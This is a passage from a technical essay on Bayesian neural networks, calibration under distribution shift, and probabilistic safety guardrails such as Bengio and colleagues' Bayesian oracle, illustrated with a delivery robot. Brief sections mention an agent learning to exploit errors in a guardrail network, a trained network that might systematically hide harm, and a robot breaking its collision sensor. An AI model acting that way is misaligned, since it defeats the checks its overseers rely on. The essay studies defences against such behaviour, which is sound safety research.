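Gaussian processes suit problems with a few measured inputs, such as speed and slope. A robot that must judge from a camera image whether someone is about to step off the kerb needs a neural network, but an ordinary neural network gives no error bars on its predictions. A Bayesian neural network provides error bars by keeping many versions of the network instead of one. "Safe with probability 99%" then refers to posterior probability, with these versions as the candidate models.

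### Many networks in place of one

A neural network turns an input x into an output by means of a long list of adjustable numbers called weights, written w. Ordinary training searches for a single list that fits the data well. The Bayesian method starts from a prior p(w), usually a normal distribution with mean zero for each weight, and combines it with the training data D:

$$p(w \mid D) = \frac{p(D \mid w)\,p(w)}{\int p(D \mid w')\,p(w')\,dw'}, \qquad p(y \mid x, D) = \int p(y \mid x, w)\,p(w \mid D)\,dw.$$

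The left-hand formula gives the posterior probability of each list of weights. The right-hand formula gives the prediction, which is the average of the outputs produced with every list, each counted in proportion to that list's posterior probability. If three equally probable networks output 2%, 3% and 40% as the chance that a pedestrian steps out, the averaged prediction is 15%. The spread of the three outputs is a measure of epistemic uncertainty, and a robot can slow down in response to it.

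Nobody can compute these integrals exactly for a network with thousands or millions of weights, so engineers approximate them. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo draws sets of weights by simulating a particle moving over a surface defined by the posterior, and its samples follow the posterior if it runs long enough. Variational inference needs much less computation and replaces the posterior with a simpler distribution, usually a normal one. Monte Carlo dropout needs even less. It switches off random parts of a trained network at each prediction and treats the results as samples.

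### A certificate from sampled networks

Cardelli, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2019), in *Statistical Guarantees for the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks*, showed how to turn a posterior into a certificate. For the delivery robot, the procedure would go like this:

1. The engineers choose a region T of inputs and a requirement. Say T contains all speeds up to 5 km/h on all slopes up to 5%, and the predicted stopping distance must stay below 1 m throughout.
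2. They draw one list of weights from the posterior, which gives them an ordinary network.
3. A verification program either proves that this network meets the requirement at every point of T or finds that it does not.
4. They repeat this with fresh draws and report the share of networks that pass.

Cardelli and colleagues worked with images of handwritten digits and traffic signs, where the requirement was that no small change to the image should alter the network's output by more than a set amount. To estimate the share to within θ, with a chance of at most δ of missing by more, it is enough to draw

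$$n > \frac{1}{2\theta^2}\ln\frac{2}{\delta}$$

networks. With θ = 0.01 and δ = 0.01, that is about 26,500. An observed share of 99% then supports a claim of 98%, since the estimate may be 0.01 too high. Reducing the error to 0.001 would take about 2.65 million draws, each with its own verification. Cardelli and colleagues save much of this work with a second formula that needs fewer draws when the share is close to 0 or 1. If a preliminary 99.9% confidence interval already lies above 99%, about 1,430 draws are enough for the original accuracy.

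Later work does not use the sampling. In *Tight Verification of Probabilistic Robustness in Bayesian Neural Networks*, Batten, Hosseini and Lomuscio (2024) search for whole regions of safe weights and bound their total posterior probability. Their bounds are up to 40% tighter than earlier ones.

The 99% confidence in this calculation is about the posterior. It resembles the outer level of a two-level guarantee, except that the randomness comes from which weights the computer drew rather than which calibration cases were available. Engineers can increase this confidence simply by running the computer longer. If they measured all their stops on dry asphalt, the share of networks that predict a short stopping distance may be 99% after 26,500 draws and still 99% after 26 million, but the extra draws won't change how far the robot slides on ice. Cardelli and colleagues acknowledge this dependence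 on the posterior. They draw weights from the posterior "or its approximation", and the result holds for whichever of the two the engineers used.

*A Bayesian Framework for Safe Optimal Control of Unknown Systems* (2026) certifies a controller at level 1 − α if the number of violations in a validation set stays within a limit derived from α. The method aims somewhat below the limit so that it rarely rejects a good controller because of an unlucky validation set. The count tests the posterior against the real machine if the validation cases are recorded runs, but it has the same limitation as the sampled networks if the cases are simulated from the posterior.

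Posterior probabilities match frequencies when the assumptions hold. *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk* (2026) reports that the 90% intervals of carefully computed posteriors contained the truth 90% of the time on 3,120 constructed problems with known answers. A poor approximation of the posterior can break this match even in simulation. *Amortized Factor Inference Networks for Posterior Inference* (2026) presents a network trained to output posteriors directly, in milliseconds. The network's 90% intervals covered 87.5% of the true values on problems of the sizes it had trained on, but 57% and 74% on two groups of larger problems.

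### Three posteriors on one roundabout

Michelmore, Wicker and colleagues (2019), in *Uncertainty Quantification with Statistical Guarantees in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Control*, applied the same sample-size formula to a simulated car that a Bayesian network steered from camera images. They used it to estimate what they call probabilistic safety, which is the share of simulated drives in which the car stays within its safety limits. They also used it to estimate decision confidence, the share of sampled networks whose steering angle is close to the one the car chooses. Both estimates have the same kind of error bound, but only probabilistic safety measures what happens to the car.

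Michelmore and colleagues trained the networks only on drives at clear noon, then tested them at the entrance to a roundabout in several kinds of weather. With Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, 76.6% of drives were safe, and with variational inference 91%, each to within 5 percentage points. These two networks had the same kind of prior, so much of the difference probably comes from the approximation. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo did worse even though it would sample from the exact posterior if run long enough. With Monte Carlo dropout, 100% of drives were safe in the training weather and 87% across several conditions without rain, but only 58% when rain was included.

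Both dropout figures can be correct, since they describe different mixtures of weather. If the second figure pools all the drives, at least a third of them must have been rainy. With fewer rainy drives, the average could not have fallen so far even if the car had failed on every one of them. In a town where it rains on one drive in ten, the same car would be safe on at least 78% of drives. The formula's error bound of 5 points does not show which mixture is right.

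Michelmore and colleagues had more success when they used the posterior as an alarm. They placed the car 40 metres from a stationary vehicle, watched how the networks' disagreement rose as it approached, and used this to set thresholds. The car slowed down if decision confidence fell below 0.7, and braked and called for a human driver if it fell below 0.6. This raised the share of safe drives in unfamiliar conditions from 0% to 90%, while in familiar conditions the car stayed safe and never asked for help. This is good evidence that disagreement among sampled networks can be useful. But the 90% is a frequency they measured in the simulator, after choosing thresholds that worked there, and nobody could have obtained it from the posterior alone.

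### When none of the candidates is right

The car in this experiment could have met a fork with a traffic island in the middle. Suppose human drivers steer left (−1) half the time and right (+1) the other half, and engineers fit a model in which the steering angle follows a single normal distribution. The best fit has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. After 10,000 recorded drives, the posterior standard deviation of the mean is about

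$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{10{,}000}} = 0.01.$$

The true average steering angle is close to 0, and the posterior is now tightly concentrated around it. A car that steers by this average hits the island, though no human driver ever did. After a million drives, the posterior standard deviation falls to 0.001, a tenth of what it was, but the car still hits the island.

The usual checks do not reveal this. Nearly every network sampled from the posterior would steer within 0.05 of 0, so decision confidence would be close to 100%. The model's 95% interval for a single driver runs from about −2 to 2 and contains every recorded angle, so a coverage test would find no overconfidence. *BC-MPPI* (2025), which uses a Bayesian network to score a robot's candidate paths for safety, suggests proving that the posterior variance stays below a threshold in every state the robot can reach. This check would probably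 miss the problem too, because the variance at the fork is only 0.0001.

Kato, Tax and Loog (2022), in *A view on model misspecification in uncertainty quantification*, use such a split road to illustrate misspecification. Bayesian methods and ensembles usually measure epistemic uncertainty by comparing the models that the learner can represent, so they can't measure how far all those models are from the truth. One remedy is a larger set of models. For example, Michelmore and colleagues divided the steering angles into bins and had the network give a probability for each bin, which allows one peak on the left and another on the right. Kato and colleagues point out that finding the best model in a larger set also takes more data. In theory, a big enough network can represent any function, but training is not guaranteed to find the right one.

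One might expect Bayesian averaging to help, since an average of several wrong models can be better than any one of them. Masegosa (2019), in *Learning under Model Misspecification*, explains why it often doesn't. The loss of an averaged model is at most the average loss of its members:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\left[-\ln \mathbb{E}_{w}\,p(x \mid w)\right] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{w}\,\mathbb{E}_{x}\left[-\ln p(x \mid w)\right].$$

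Good predictions require a small left-hand side. As data accumulates, the Bayesian posterior minimises the right-hand side by concentrating on the best single model.

At the fork, suppose the candidates are normal distributions with a fixed standard deviation of 0.5 and different means. The best single candidate has mean 0 and assigns a probability density of 0.11 to each angle that drivers choose. An equal mixture of the candidates with means −1 and +1 assigns 0.40. But the posterior weight on those two candidates shrinks toward zero as data accumulate, because each alone fits half the drivers terribly. Masegosa proposes a different posterior that also rewards disagreement between candidates, and reports better predictions in experiments with neural networks. At the fork, this posterior would keep weight on both groups of candidates, and their disagreement could set off the alarm. But its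 probabilities would no longer be the probability of each model given the data, so a certificate based on them would need a new interpretation.

### When a constant input changes

Misspecification makes the posterior too narrow. The posterior can also be too wide in places, and Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021) found in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* that this harms predictions when the inputs change after training.

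Suppose the robot has a rain sensor that read exactly zero on every training run. The network multiplies the reading by a weight, and the product is always zero, so the data give no information about that weight. If the prior treats the weight as independent of the others, its posterior is the same as its prior. Ordinary training with a penalty on large weights sets the weight to zero. When it rains for the first time, the reading has no effect on the ordinary network, but each sampled Bayesian network multiplies it by a random weight drawn from the prior and passes the result on.

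In images of handwritten digits, the pixels near the edge are always black and have the same effect. If a hundred of these pixels rise from 0 to 1, they add a random amount with standard deviation 1 to the input of every first-layer unit, given the prior standard deviation of 0.1 per weight used in the study's main experiments. These random amounts would cancel in the average in a linear model, but they generally don't in a neural network, because its units respond nonlinearly. Izmailov and colleagues prove that the problem also arises with any fixed linear relation among the inputs, such as two neighbouring pixels that always have the same value. Random noise breaks such relations, which fits their finding that noise hurt Bayesian networks most.

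A small training set can create the same problem, because many combinations of inputs do not vary in it. With 50 training images of digits, the Bayesian network classified 53.4% of test images correctly and the ordinary one 66.4%. With 1,000 images, both classified about 90% correctly.

The most striking result concerns CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. On heavily pixelated versions of the test photographs, the near-exact Bayesian average classified 44% correctly, compared with 69% for a single network with ordinary training. The Bayesian network had been better on the original photographs by more than five percentage points. Its results come from a companion study, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021), *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, which ran Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on 512 specialised chips and used as much computation as 60 million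 ordinary passes through the training data. The companion study also gives average accuracy over all types and intensities of corruption:

| Method | Original photographs | Corrupted photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 89.6% | 70.9% |
| Single network | 83.4% | 71.0% |
| Ensemble of 50 networks | 88.5% | 77.0% |
| Variational inference | 86.5% | 75.4% |
| Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (a cheaper sampling method) | 89.3% | 78.8% |

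Pixelation at full strength is therefore an extreme case. Averaged over all corruptions, the near-exact posterior was about as accurate as a single network, but every approximation in the table that required less computation was more accurate. Choosing among these methods by their accuracy on ordinary test photographs would have meant picking the one that did worst on corrupted photographs.

### Calibration figures

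These figures all measure accuracy, and a probabilistic guarantee can still hold when accuracy is low. A network trained without examples of rain arguably should be less confident in rain, and if its stated confidence falls along with its accuracy, a robot can respond by slowing down. Izmailov and colleagues reply that people can still easily recognise many of the corrupted images, so a network that represents uncertainty well should not be largely unsure what they show.

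Calibration is the better test of whether the Bayesian network's confidence was appropriate. It is usually measured by expected calibration error, which is computed by grouping predictions by stated confidence, taking the gap between average confidence and the share of correct answers in each group, and averaging the gaps. In *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, which used a smaller network for this comparison, Bayesian networks had a lower calibration error than a single network on average. Their calibration error was higher for pixelation and one type of noise at full strength, so their confidence gave less warning than a single network's in some of the cases where a warning was most needed. Under strong corruption generally, their calibration error was also much higher than that of ensembles.

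The companion study is more favourable to Bayesian networks. On the original photographs, single networks had the worst calibration. They were overconfident, while the other methods were slightly underconfident. When Izmailov and colleagues mixed in photographs of house numbers, the near-exact posterior was also a little better than an ensemble at telling familiar images from unfamiliar ones. Given one of each, it assigned lower confidence to the unfamiliar image about 88% of the time, compared with 85% for the ensemble. They conclude that accurate Bayesian networks deserve practical use, and their results on unshifted data support this.

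Newer studies find large calibration errors under distribution shift even in the best methods. In *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (2026), no method was better calibrated than an ensemble whose calibration error was 0.007 on ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs and 0.206 on the most heavily corrupted ones. Its accuracy on those corrupted photographs was 57.5%, so its average stated confidence was about 78% if the whole error was overconfidence.

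Recalibrating on clean data does not fix this overconfidence. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested models that classify satellite images and rescaled their confidence with a constant fitted to cloudless images. Under heavy cloud, rescaling changed one model's calibration error from 0.400 to 0.403. Ensembles helped only partly, while using a Gaussian process as the network's last layer roughly halved the overconfidence.

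Results are better for language models. *Bayesian Mixture of Experts For Large Language Models* (2025) reports that an approximate Bayesian treatment of part of a language model gave the lowest calibration error among the methods compared, including on two sets of questions that differed from the training set, where the error was 3.0% and 7.2%. Whether Bayesian averaging improves reliability under shift in general "remains unsettled", according to *Evaluating Bayesian deep learning for robust biomedical time-series classification under distribution shift* (2026), which compares nine such methods on sleep recordings. The figures above suggest that it depends on the kind of shift, which the buyer of a robot seldom knows in advance.

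### Better priors and ensembles

Izmailov and colleagues propose a prior that takes account of how the training inputs vary. If Σ is the covariance matrix of the inputs, the weights of each unit in the first layer have the prior

$$w \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\; a\,\Sigma + \epsilon I),$$

where a sets the overall scale and ε is a tiny constant. For an input that never varied, the prior variance is only ε, so the sampled networks all give it almost no weight. On corrupted CIFAR-10 photographs, this prior brought Bayesian networks level with ensembles in calibration. It did not solve everything. Accuracy under changes of contrast stayed below that of a single network, and the prior was no help when training images contained a misleading clue to the right answer that was missing in use.

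The remedy also has a safety drawback. A robot with this prior ignores its rain sensor when rain first comes, and its sampled networks agree with one another. That is right if the reading is irrelevant noise. But if the reading means that the pavement is slippery, the robot loses a warning it would have had under the old prior, when its sampled networks would have disagreed. The training data cannot show which prior is better, because the sensor reading never varied in them.

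The most popular alternative is an ensemble, in which engineers train the same network several times from different random starting points and average the predictions. Each member is trained in the ordinary way and so ignores inputs that were constant in the training data, which explains much of the ensemble's robustness. In the companion study, ensembles came closer to the near-exact posterior's predictions than variational inference did, although people often regard ensembles as a rival to Bayesian methods. Ensembles gave the same top answer as the near-exact posterior on 91.5% of the original photographs, compared with 88.8% for variational inference.

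An ensemble can't correct a mistake that all its members share. Fifty models that each predict a single normal distribution would all steer into the traffic island. *Direct Bayesian Inference of Helicity Amplitudes from Detector-Level Scattering Data* (2026), a particle physics paper, states that the spread between its ensemble's members covers the randomness of training, limited training data and the network's approximation error, but not detector effects that the simulation leaves out. The physicists estimate those effects separately and test the coverage of their posteriors in simulation before looking at any real data, and a robot maker could do the same.

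### Is the epistemic uncertainty itself calibrated?

All these methods report a spread between candidate models, and researchers have recently studied how to test whether that spread is correct. Hoarau (2026), in *Can We Trust Our Models?*, calls a model epistemically calibrated if, among cases that receive the same collection of predictions, the observed frequency of the outcome equals the average prediction. Equivalently, the predictions' average squared distance from that frequency equals their variance.

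Suppose two sampled networks predict a 10% and a 30% chance of danger, giving a mean of 20% and a variance of 0.01. If danger occurs in 20% of such cases, the average squared distance between the predictions and the observed frequency is also 0.01, and the model passes. If danger occurs in 40% of them, the average squared distance is (0.3² + 0.1²)/2 = 0.05, five times the variance.

In Hoarau's experiments, calibration depended heavily on whether the data matched the model's assumptions. Bayesian logistic regression, a simple model that separates two classes with a straight boundary, was almost perfectly calibrated in this sense on artificial data that matched its assumptions. On CIFAR-10, where no straight boundary fits, it was the second worst of the methods for which the test is designed. Monte Carlo dropout and a closely related method did best there.

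But the test is weaker than its name suggests, because it checks only whether the mean prediction matches the observed frequency. The average squared distance always equals the variance plus the squared gap between the observed frequency and the mean prediction, so the variance cancels and only the gap remains. A model that predicts the same average frequency for everyone, with no spread, therefore passes. Relatedly, Hoarau proves that in an epistemically calibrated model, the spread carries no information about the outcome beyond what the mean gives.

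Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024), in *Experts Don't Cheat*, set a stricter standard they call second-order calibration, which requires the reported variance to match how much the true probabilities differ among cases the model cannot tell apart. They show that ensembles and misspecified Gaussian processes can fail it badly, ending up confident and wrong even with a large training set. To fix this, they train the model on two independent outcomes for each input and measure how much its prediction of one improves when it is given the other.

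Suppose the robot cannot distinguish two kinds of pedestrian, equally common, who step out with probability 2% and 18%. Its prediction of 10% for everyone is calibrated. If it could observe the same situation twice, and the pedestrian stepped out the first time, the chance of a second time would be

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.02^2 + 0.5 \times 0.18^2}{0.10} = 16.4\%.$$

Multiplying the increase from 10% to 16.4% by the original 10% gives a variance of 0.0064, or a standard deviation of 8 percentage points. The probability for each kind of pedestrian differs from the average by exactly this amount. If the kind of pedestrian were already known, the first outcome would not change the model's prediction.

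Johnson and colleagues tested this method on ambiguous photographs that several people had labelled, and it beat the existing methods they compared it with. Photographs suit the method because a second person can always label the same one, but a street crossing happens only once. The maker could restage the crossing with actors or in a simulator, but the second outcome, and therefore the measured uncertainty, would come from the actors or the simulator.

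Manchingal, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Epistemic Artificial Intelligence is Essential for Machine Learning Models*, doubt that any single posterior can express ignorance properly. Someone who draws from a pack of unknown cards may give the ace of spades a probability of 1/52, the same as for a standard pack. They propose that the model output a set of probability distributions instead, and report that such models were better calibrated on CIFAR-10 than Bayesian networks and ensembles. A set avoids the false precision of one number, but someone still has to choose its size, and a set that is too small can exclude the truth, just as a prior can.

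## Bounding harm across many candidate models

In the earlier example, the robot's three networks predict a 2%, 3% and 40% chance that the pedestrian steps out. Averaging them gives 15%, which is too low by a factor of almost three if the third network is right. The robot could act on the highest prediction instead, but then a single absurd candidate model could stop it from ever moving. A theorem published in 2024, part of a wider programme to give AI systems quantitative safety guarantees, gives a rule for which candidates the robot may ignore.

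### A world model, a specification and a verifier

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) sets out this programme, which has three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier proves that the system meets the specification, or bounds the probability that it does not. For the delivery robot, the world model would describe how the wheels grip and how people move, and the specification might allow at most a 1% chance of touching anyone during a round. The verifier would check whether the control software stays within that limit.

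Dalrymple and colleagues rank the possible versions of each component by how much safety they would provide. World models range from a trained simulator that nobody can inspect to models that experts have audited or proved consistent with the laws of physics. The scale for verifiers runs from 0 to 10, and only levels 8 to 10 count as strong guarantees. Ordinary testing ranks low because it assumes conditions in use will resemble those in the tests. To show what theory can add, they mention that about a quarter of bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and that better engineering theory later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade.

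The guarantee is defined relative to the world model, so even a flawless verifier could certify the robot using a world model that leaves out ice. One protection is to use many candidate theories as the world model and have the verifier account for the dangerous ones.

### Which theories to keep

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, imagine a committee whose members all have theories that fit the data. One member is right, but nobody knows which. A majority vote may overrule that member, whereas the highest harm estimate on the committee is always at least as high as the correct one. Since some theories are much less plausible than others, the posterior decides who stays on the committee:

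1. Rank the theories by posterior weight, with the likeliest first, and call the weights $w_1, w_2, \ldots$
2. Keep the nth theory if $w_n \ge \alpha\,(w_1 + \dots + w_n)$, so that it has at least a fraction α of the combined weight of itself and all likelier theories.
3. For the action under consideration, find the highest probability of harm that any kept theory gives.
4. Refuse the action if this probability exceeds a limit C.

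In this method, α is a plausibility cutoff, not a failure probability. The table shows how it might work for a robot deciding whether to drive at 6 km/h.

| Theory | Posterior weight | Share of the combined weight | Chance of hitting someone |
|---|---|---|---|
| The pavement is dry | 90% | 100% | 0.1% |
| The pavement is damp | 9.9% | 9.9% | 2% |
| The pavement is icy | 0.1% | 0.1% | 60% |

The average chance of harm is 0.35%. With α = 5%, the robot keeps the first two theories, and the bound is 2%. With α = 0.05%, it also keeps the icy theory, and the bound rises to 60%. If the limit C is 5%, the robot drives when α = 5% and refuses when α = 0.05%.

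The theorem specifies how small α has to be. Let $p^*$ be the prior weight of the true theory $\tau^*$. If $\alpha < \delta p^*$, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

$$P(H \mid x, \tau^*, D_t) \;\le\; \max_{i \text{ kept at time } t} P(H \mid x, \tau_i, D_t) \quad \text{for all times } t \text{ and all actions } x,$$

where H is the harmful event and $D_t$ the data so far. The observations need not be independent, so the theorem still applies if the robot chooses its routes according to what it has learned. A single δ also covers the robot's whole life, and the maker does not have to divide it among decisions. In the remaining share δ of possible histories, though, the robot may rely on a bound that is too low.

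When the observations are independent, the true theory's posterior weight tends to 1, and the robot can follow a simpler rule of using only the theory with the highest product of posterior weight and harm probability. This rule is guaranteed to work only after some number of observations, which the theorem does not give.

Keeping several theories also helps when the data cannot separate them. Suppose a switch in the bumper records collisions. On one theory, harm means hitting somebody, and on another it means the switch records a hit. As long as the switch works, both theories predict the same data, and their relative weight never changes. Their predictions differ for an action that would break the switch. If α is small enough, the robot keeps both theories and refuses that action.

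### Why the truth rarely loses its weight

The proof has to show that the robot is unlikely to discard the true theory. Suppose a coin is fair, and the only rival theory is that it always lands heads. Each head doubles the rival's weight relative to the true theory's, and the first tail eliminates the rival. Seven heads in a row multiply the rival's relative weight by 128, but a fair coin has only a 1 in 128 chance of producing them.

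Any other candidate model gains weight relative to the true model only when it assigned the observed data a higher probability than the true model did. Because the true model generates the data, this doesn't happen often enough for the other model's relative weight to grow on average. If that relative weight starts at 1, it has at most a 1% probability of reaching 100, because it is never negative and a higher probability would make its average exceed 1.

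Bengio and colleagues apply this argument to the inverse of the truth's posterior weight, which they compare to the price of a stock. Nobody can profit on average from holding this stock, so its price has at most a 1% chance of ever rising a hundredfold. If the chance were higher, an investor could buy, sell after the rise and make money on average. By the same reasoning, with probability at least 1 − δ, the truth's posterior weight never falls below $\delta p^*$. Since α is smaller than that, the robot then keeps the true theory, and the highest estimate among the kept theories is at least as high as the true theory's.

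### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested the rule on a simulated gambling machine with ten arms. Each arm has ten features, visible to the player, that are randomly on or off. A hidden list determines which features earn a reward. Pulling an arm yields one unit for each listed feature that is on, plus normally distributed noise with standard deviation 1. There are $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ possible lists, and each is a theory with equal prior weight.

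The machine explodes if a single reward exceeds a threshold. This threshold is the mean reward of the best arm, averaged over many random machines, so the arms with the highest average rewards are also the most dangerous. An episode ends after 25 pulls, or earlier if the machine explodes or the guardrail rejects all ten arms.

Each theory has a prior weight of 1/1,024, so for δ = 0.01 the theorem requires

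$$\alpha < \frac{0.01}{1{,}024} \approx 0.00001.$$

Over 10,000 episodes, small values of α led to few explosions and little reward, because the guardrail rejected almost every arm. At the start all theories have equal weight, and when α is below about 0.001 the guardrail keeps all of them, including the theory that every feature adds to the reward. The explosion threshold is about 4.1, so under that theory an arm with three features on has a 13% chance of exploding, and a limit of C = 10% permits only arms with at most two features on. Only about 5% of random arms qualify. In about 57% of episodes none of the ten arms qualifies, and the episode ends before the first pull.

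When the player can start, it learns slowly. If two theories' predictions of an arm's mean reward differ by one unit, each pull of that arm shifts the logarithm of their relative weight by 0.5 on average. It takes about 23 such pulls, nearly the whole episode, to push a wrong theory's weight below the cutoff of 0.00001. The permitted arms also have few features on, so pulling them gives the player little information about which features increase the reward.

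With α close to 1, the guardrail kept little more than the most likely theory and rarely rejected an arm, and the player often died. With middling values, it performed much like a simpler guardrail that averages the harm probability over all theories, sometimes with fewer deaths and more reward and sometimes with the reverse. Taking the highest estimate therefore had no clear advantage in this test at the settings where the player could earn a lot of reward.

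A guardrail that used the true theory also failed when the limit C was 10%. If every pull has a 10% chance of causing an explosion, the chance of at least one explosion in 25 pulls is 93%. The theorem covers the whole episode, but it bounds the risk of each action separately, so C must be small enough for the number of actions.

Bengio and colleagues also checked how often the bound was at least as high as the true probability of harm, this time with a player who pulled arms at random and never exploded. The theorem guarantees a frequency of at least 1 − 1,024α, which guarantees nothing once α exceeds about 0.001. When α was large, the observed frequency was well above this minimum, but the bound was usually too low for arms with a true harm probability of 50%. The overall frequency was high because of the less dangerous arms, where an error matters least.

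These results came from favourable conditions, because the simulation drew the hidden list from the player's 1,024 theories using the player's starting probabilities.

### Larger sets, and sets without the truth

Each additional feature doubles the number of theories and halves the largest permissible α. The table shows this for δ = 1%. The last column gives the number of random draws from the posterior needed for a 99% chance of finding a theory whose weight is exactly at the cutoff.

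| Features | Theories | α must be below | Informative pulls to discard a wrong theory | Posterior draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 0.00001 | 23 | 470,000 |
| 20 | about 1 million | 0.00000001 | 37 | 480 million |
| 30 | about 1 billion | 0.00000000001 | 51 | 490 billion |

The amount of data needed grows much more slowly than α shrinks, because the evidence from successive observations multiplies. Computation is the harder problem, since Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that finding the kept theories is much more difficult than approximating the posterior, and the table suggests how much more.

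With an open-ended set of theories, the prior weights cannot all be equal. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes giving more weight to simpler theories, for instance those with a shorter description. If each extra bit of description halves the prior weight, a true theory that takes 1,000 bits (about 125 letters of text) has a weight of roughly $2^{-1000}$. α must then be a hundred times smaller than that. By the same arithmetic as in the table, about 1,400 informative observations would discard a wrong theory with the same prior weight. But nobody knows how long the true theory's description is, so to set α, the engineers must guess an upper limit on its length, much as users of SafeOpt must guess the norm B.

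If the set does not contain the truth, $p^*$ is zero, so no positive α satisfies the condition and the theorem guarantees nothing. With independent data, the posterior still concentrates on the theories closest to the truth, or swings between them forever if several are equally close. But closeness depends on all the data, most of which may have nothing to do with harm. Suppose the robot has two theories, that pavements are always dry and that they are always icy, but in reality one day in a hundred is icy. After a few dry weeks it will have discarded the icy theory. On the first icy morning, its highest estimate of harm will therefore still assume dry pavement.

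### Open problems and later work

Bengio and colleagues list overcaution among six open problems. Some simple theories may fit any amount of data and still predict harm from harmless actions, and the theorem does not limit how much these theories restrict the robot. A possible remedy is a mentor who demonstrates safe behaviour. Harmless demonstrations would count against a theory that predicted harm from them, but only for actions the mentor is willing to try.

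Other problems concern computation. Bengio and colleagues suggest training a neural network to estimate posterior weights quickly and to search for plausible theories that predict harm. They ask how to correct for the network's errors, which an agent that proposes actions might learn to exploit. For example, if the truth has a weight of 0.00002 and the network underestimates it by a factor of three, the robot discards the truth even though α meets the theorem's condition.

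*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) takes up several of these problems. It describes a network that would estimate the posterior probability of statements in ordinary language, including statements about harm. This addresses another problem on the 2024 list, which was how to assign a probability to a verbal description of harm. The guardrail withholds an answer if releasing it would raise the estimated log-odds of harm too much compared with giving no answer.

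This guardrail uses the posterior average, whereas the 2024 rule uses the highest estimate among kept theories. Averaging avoids the search for pessimistic theories and should reduce overcaution. But in the pavement example, the icy theory would add only 0.06 percentage points to the estimated risk, so the robot would drive.

The 2026 paper still requires that at least one correct model be in the set. To meet this requirement, Bengio and colleagues include every causal model that can be written as a computer program of any length, which they argue covers every known scientific model. This reasonably answers the worry that the truth has zero weight, but that weight may still be tiny, and a finite data set may not raise it enough to affect the average. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee is relative to the posterior, and that their theorems do not settle whether the posterior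 captures the relevant hazards.

One proposal is to account for the network's errors with safety margins. If the network's estimate is usually within one percentage point of the posterior, a limit of 5% becomes 4%. This calculation requires knowing the size of the error, but the proposal leaves measuring it to future work, along with finding efficient ways to approximate the posterior.

Their main new theorem concerns a different danger, that training might accidentally produce a network that systematically hides harm. It bounds this probability by the product of two numbers: the largest share of dangerous networks among untrained networks with a similar training loss, and the factor by which training can increase that share. They expect the share to be tiny, because large-scale harm would need many coordinated errors. In their example, a chatbot would have to make a harmful error in each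 of 100 conversational turns with each of 100 users. If the errors were independent and each had a probability of 1%, the probability of all 10,000 occurring would be $10^{-20{,}000}$. They say this figure is only illustrative and that in practice nobody can directly compute either number in the bound.

The theorem does not cover mistakes caused by too little data or computing power. For example, a delivery robot that has never encountered ice may brake too late, and one such mistake can be enough to cause harm.

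### Objections to the programme

The most common objection is that no world model can be good enough. Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that proofs apply to symbols and not to the physical world. Engineers used formal verification on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. Verification could rule out certain programming errors, but it did not guarantee that the rover would land safely or that its transistors would work. According to an analysis Dickson cites, software accounts for only about 20% of the risk that a Mars mission fails.

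Dickson considers biology even less tractable. He argues that predicting whether a new virus would harm people would require simulating a human body for years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds objects that such models would take "a thousand years of progress in microbiology".

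A commenter on Dickson's post replies that the programme's actual proposals are narrower, such as a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain listed pathogens. Dalrymple and colleagues do propose that synthesiser, which mainly requires a check against a list. But they also propose an AI that verifies, for any given sequence, that the risk of harmful applications is below a set bound. That would need much of the biology that Dickson and Hatfield-Dodds consider out of reach.

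Dalrymple and colleagues anticipate the general objection and give three replies. First, a world model can include its own uncertainty. If it is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a plan of n steps that is safe according to the model is safe in reality with probability at least $(1-\epsilon)^n$. Even for ε = 0.01%, this bound falls to 37% after 10,000 steps, and someone has to justify the value of ε. Second, they argue that an AI able to carry out complicated dangerous plans reliably would show that accurate world models are possible. This may hold for the advanced systems that concern them most, but a robot can run into someone without that ability. Third, they argue that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit, so outsiders can challenge them. This seems to me the strongest reply, though it is a better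 argument for writing down the assumptions than for calling the result a guarantee.

An inaccurate model can also be useful if it overestimates danger. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that engineers could specify a set of possible behaviours and require safety for all of them, instead of predicting what people will do. The robot's makers could assume that anyone nearby might run in any direction at 3 metres per second. If the robot needs a second to stop, it must slow down for everyone within at least 3 metres of its path. This is feasible on a quiet street, but the robot would hardly move on a busy one.

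Hatfield-Dodds also objects that the approach is uncompetitive as a substitute for generally capable AI, although he favours using AI to write verified software. Dalrymple and colleagues expect the cost to fall, since developers could reuse specifications and verification methods for each new system. In *Provably Safe AI*, Max Tegmark argues for removing the competitive disadvantage by making artificial general intelligence illegal without quantitative safety bounds, as it is illegal to sell drugs without them. The comparison supports requiring numbers, but those for drugs come mostly from trials on samples of patients, not from a verified model of the human body.

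Dalrymple and colleagues also recommend monitoring the system while it runs for signs that the world model is wrong, and handing control to a simpler backup system when such signs appear. The backup has to suit the situation, because switching off the controller of a moving car is itself dangerous. A guardrail that can only refuse actions has the same problem. If the delivery robot is halfway across a road when every available action is too risky under every kept theory of the traffic, refusing them all leaves it standing there, which may be the worst choice.

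## Conformal prediction and the average it protects

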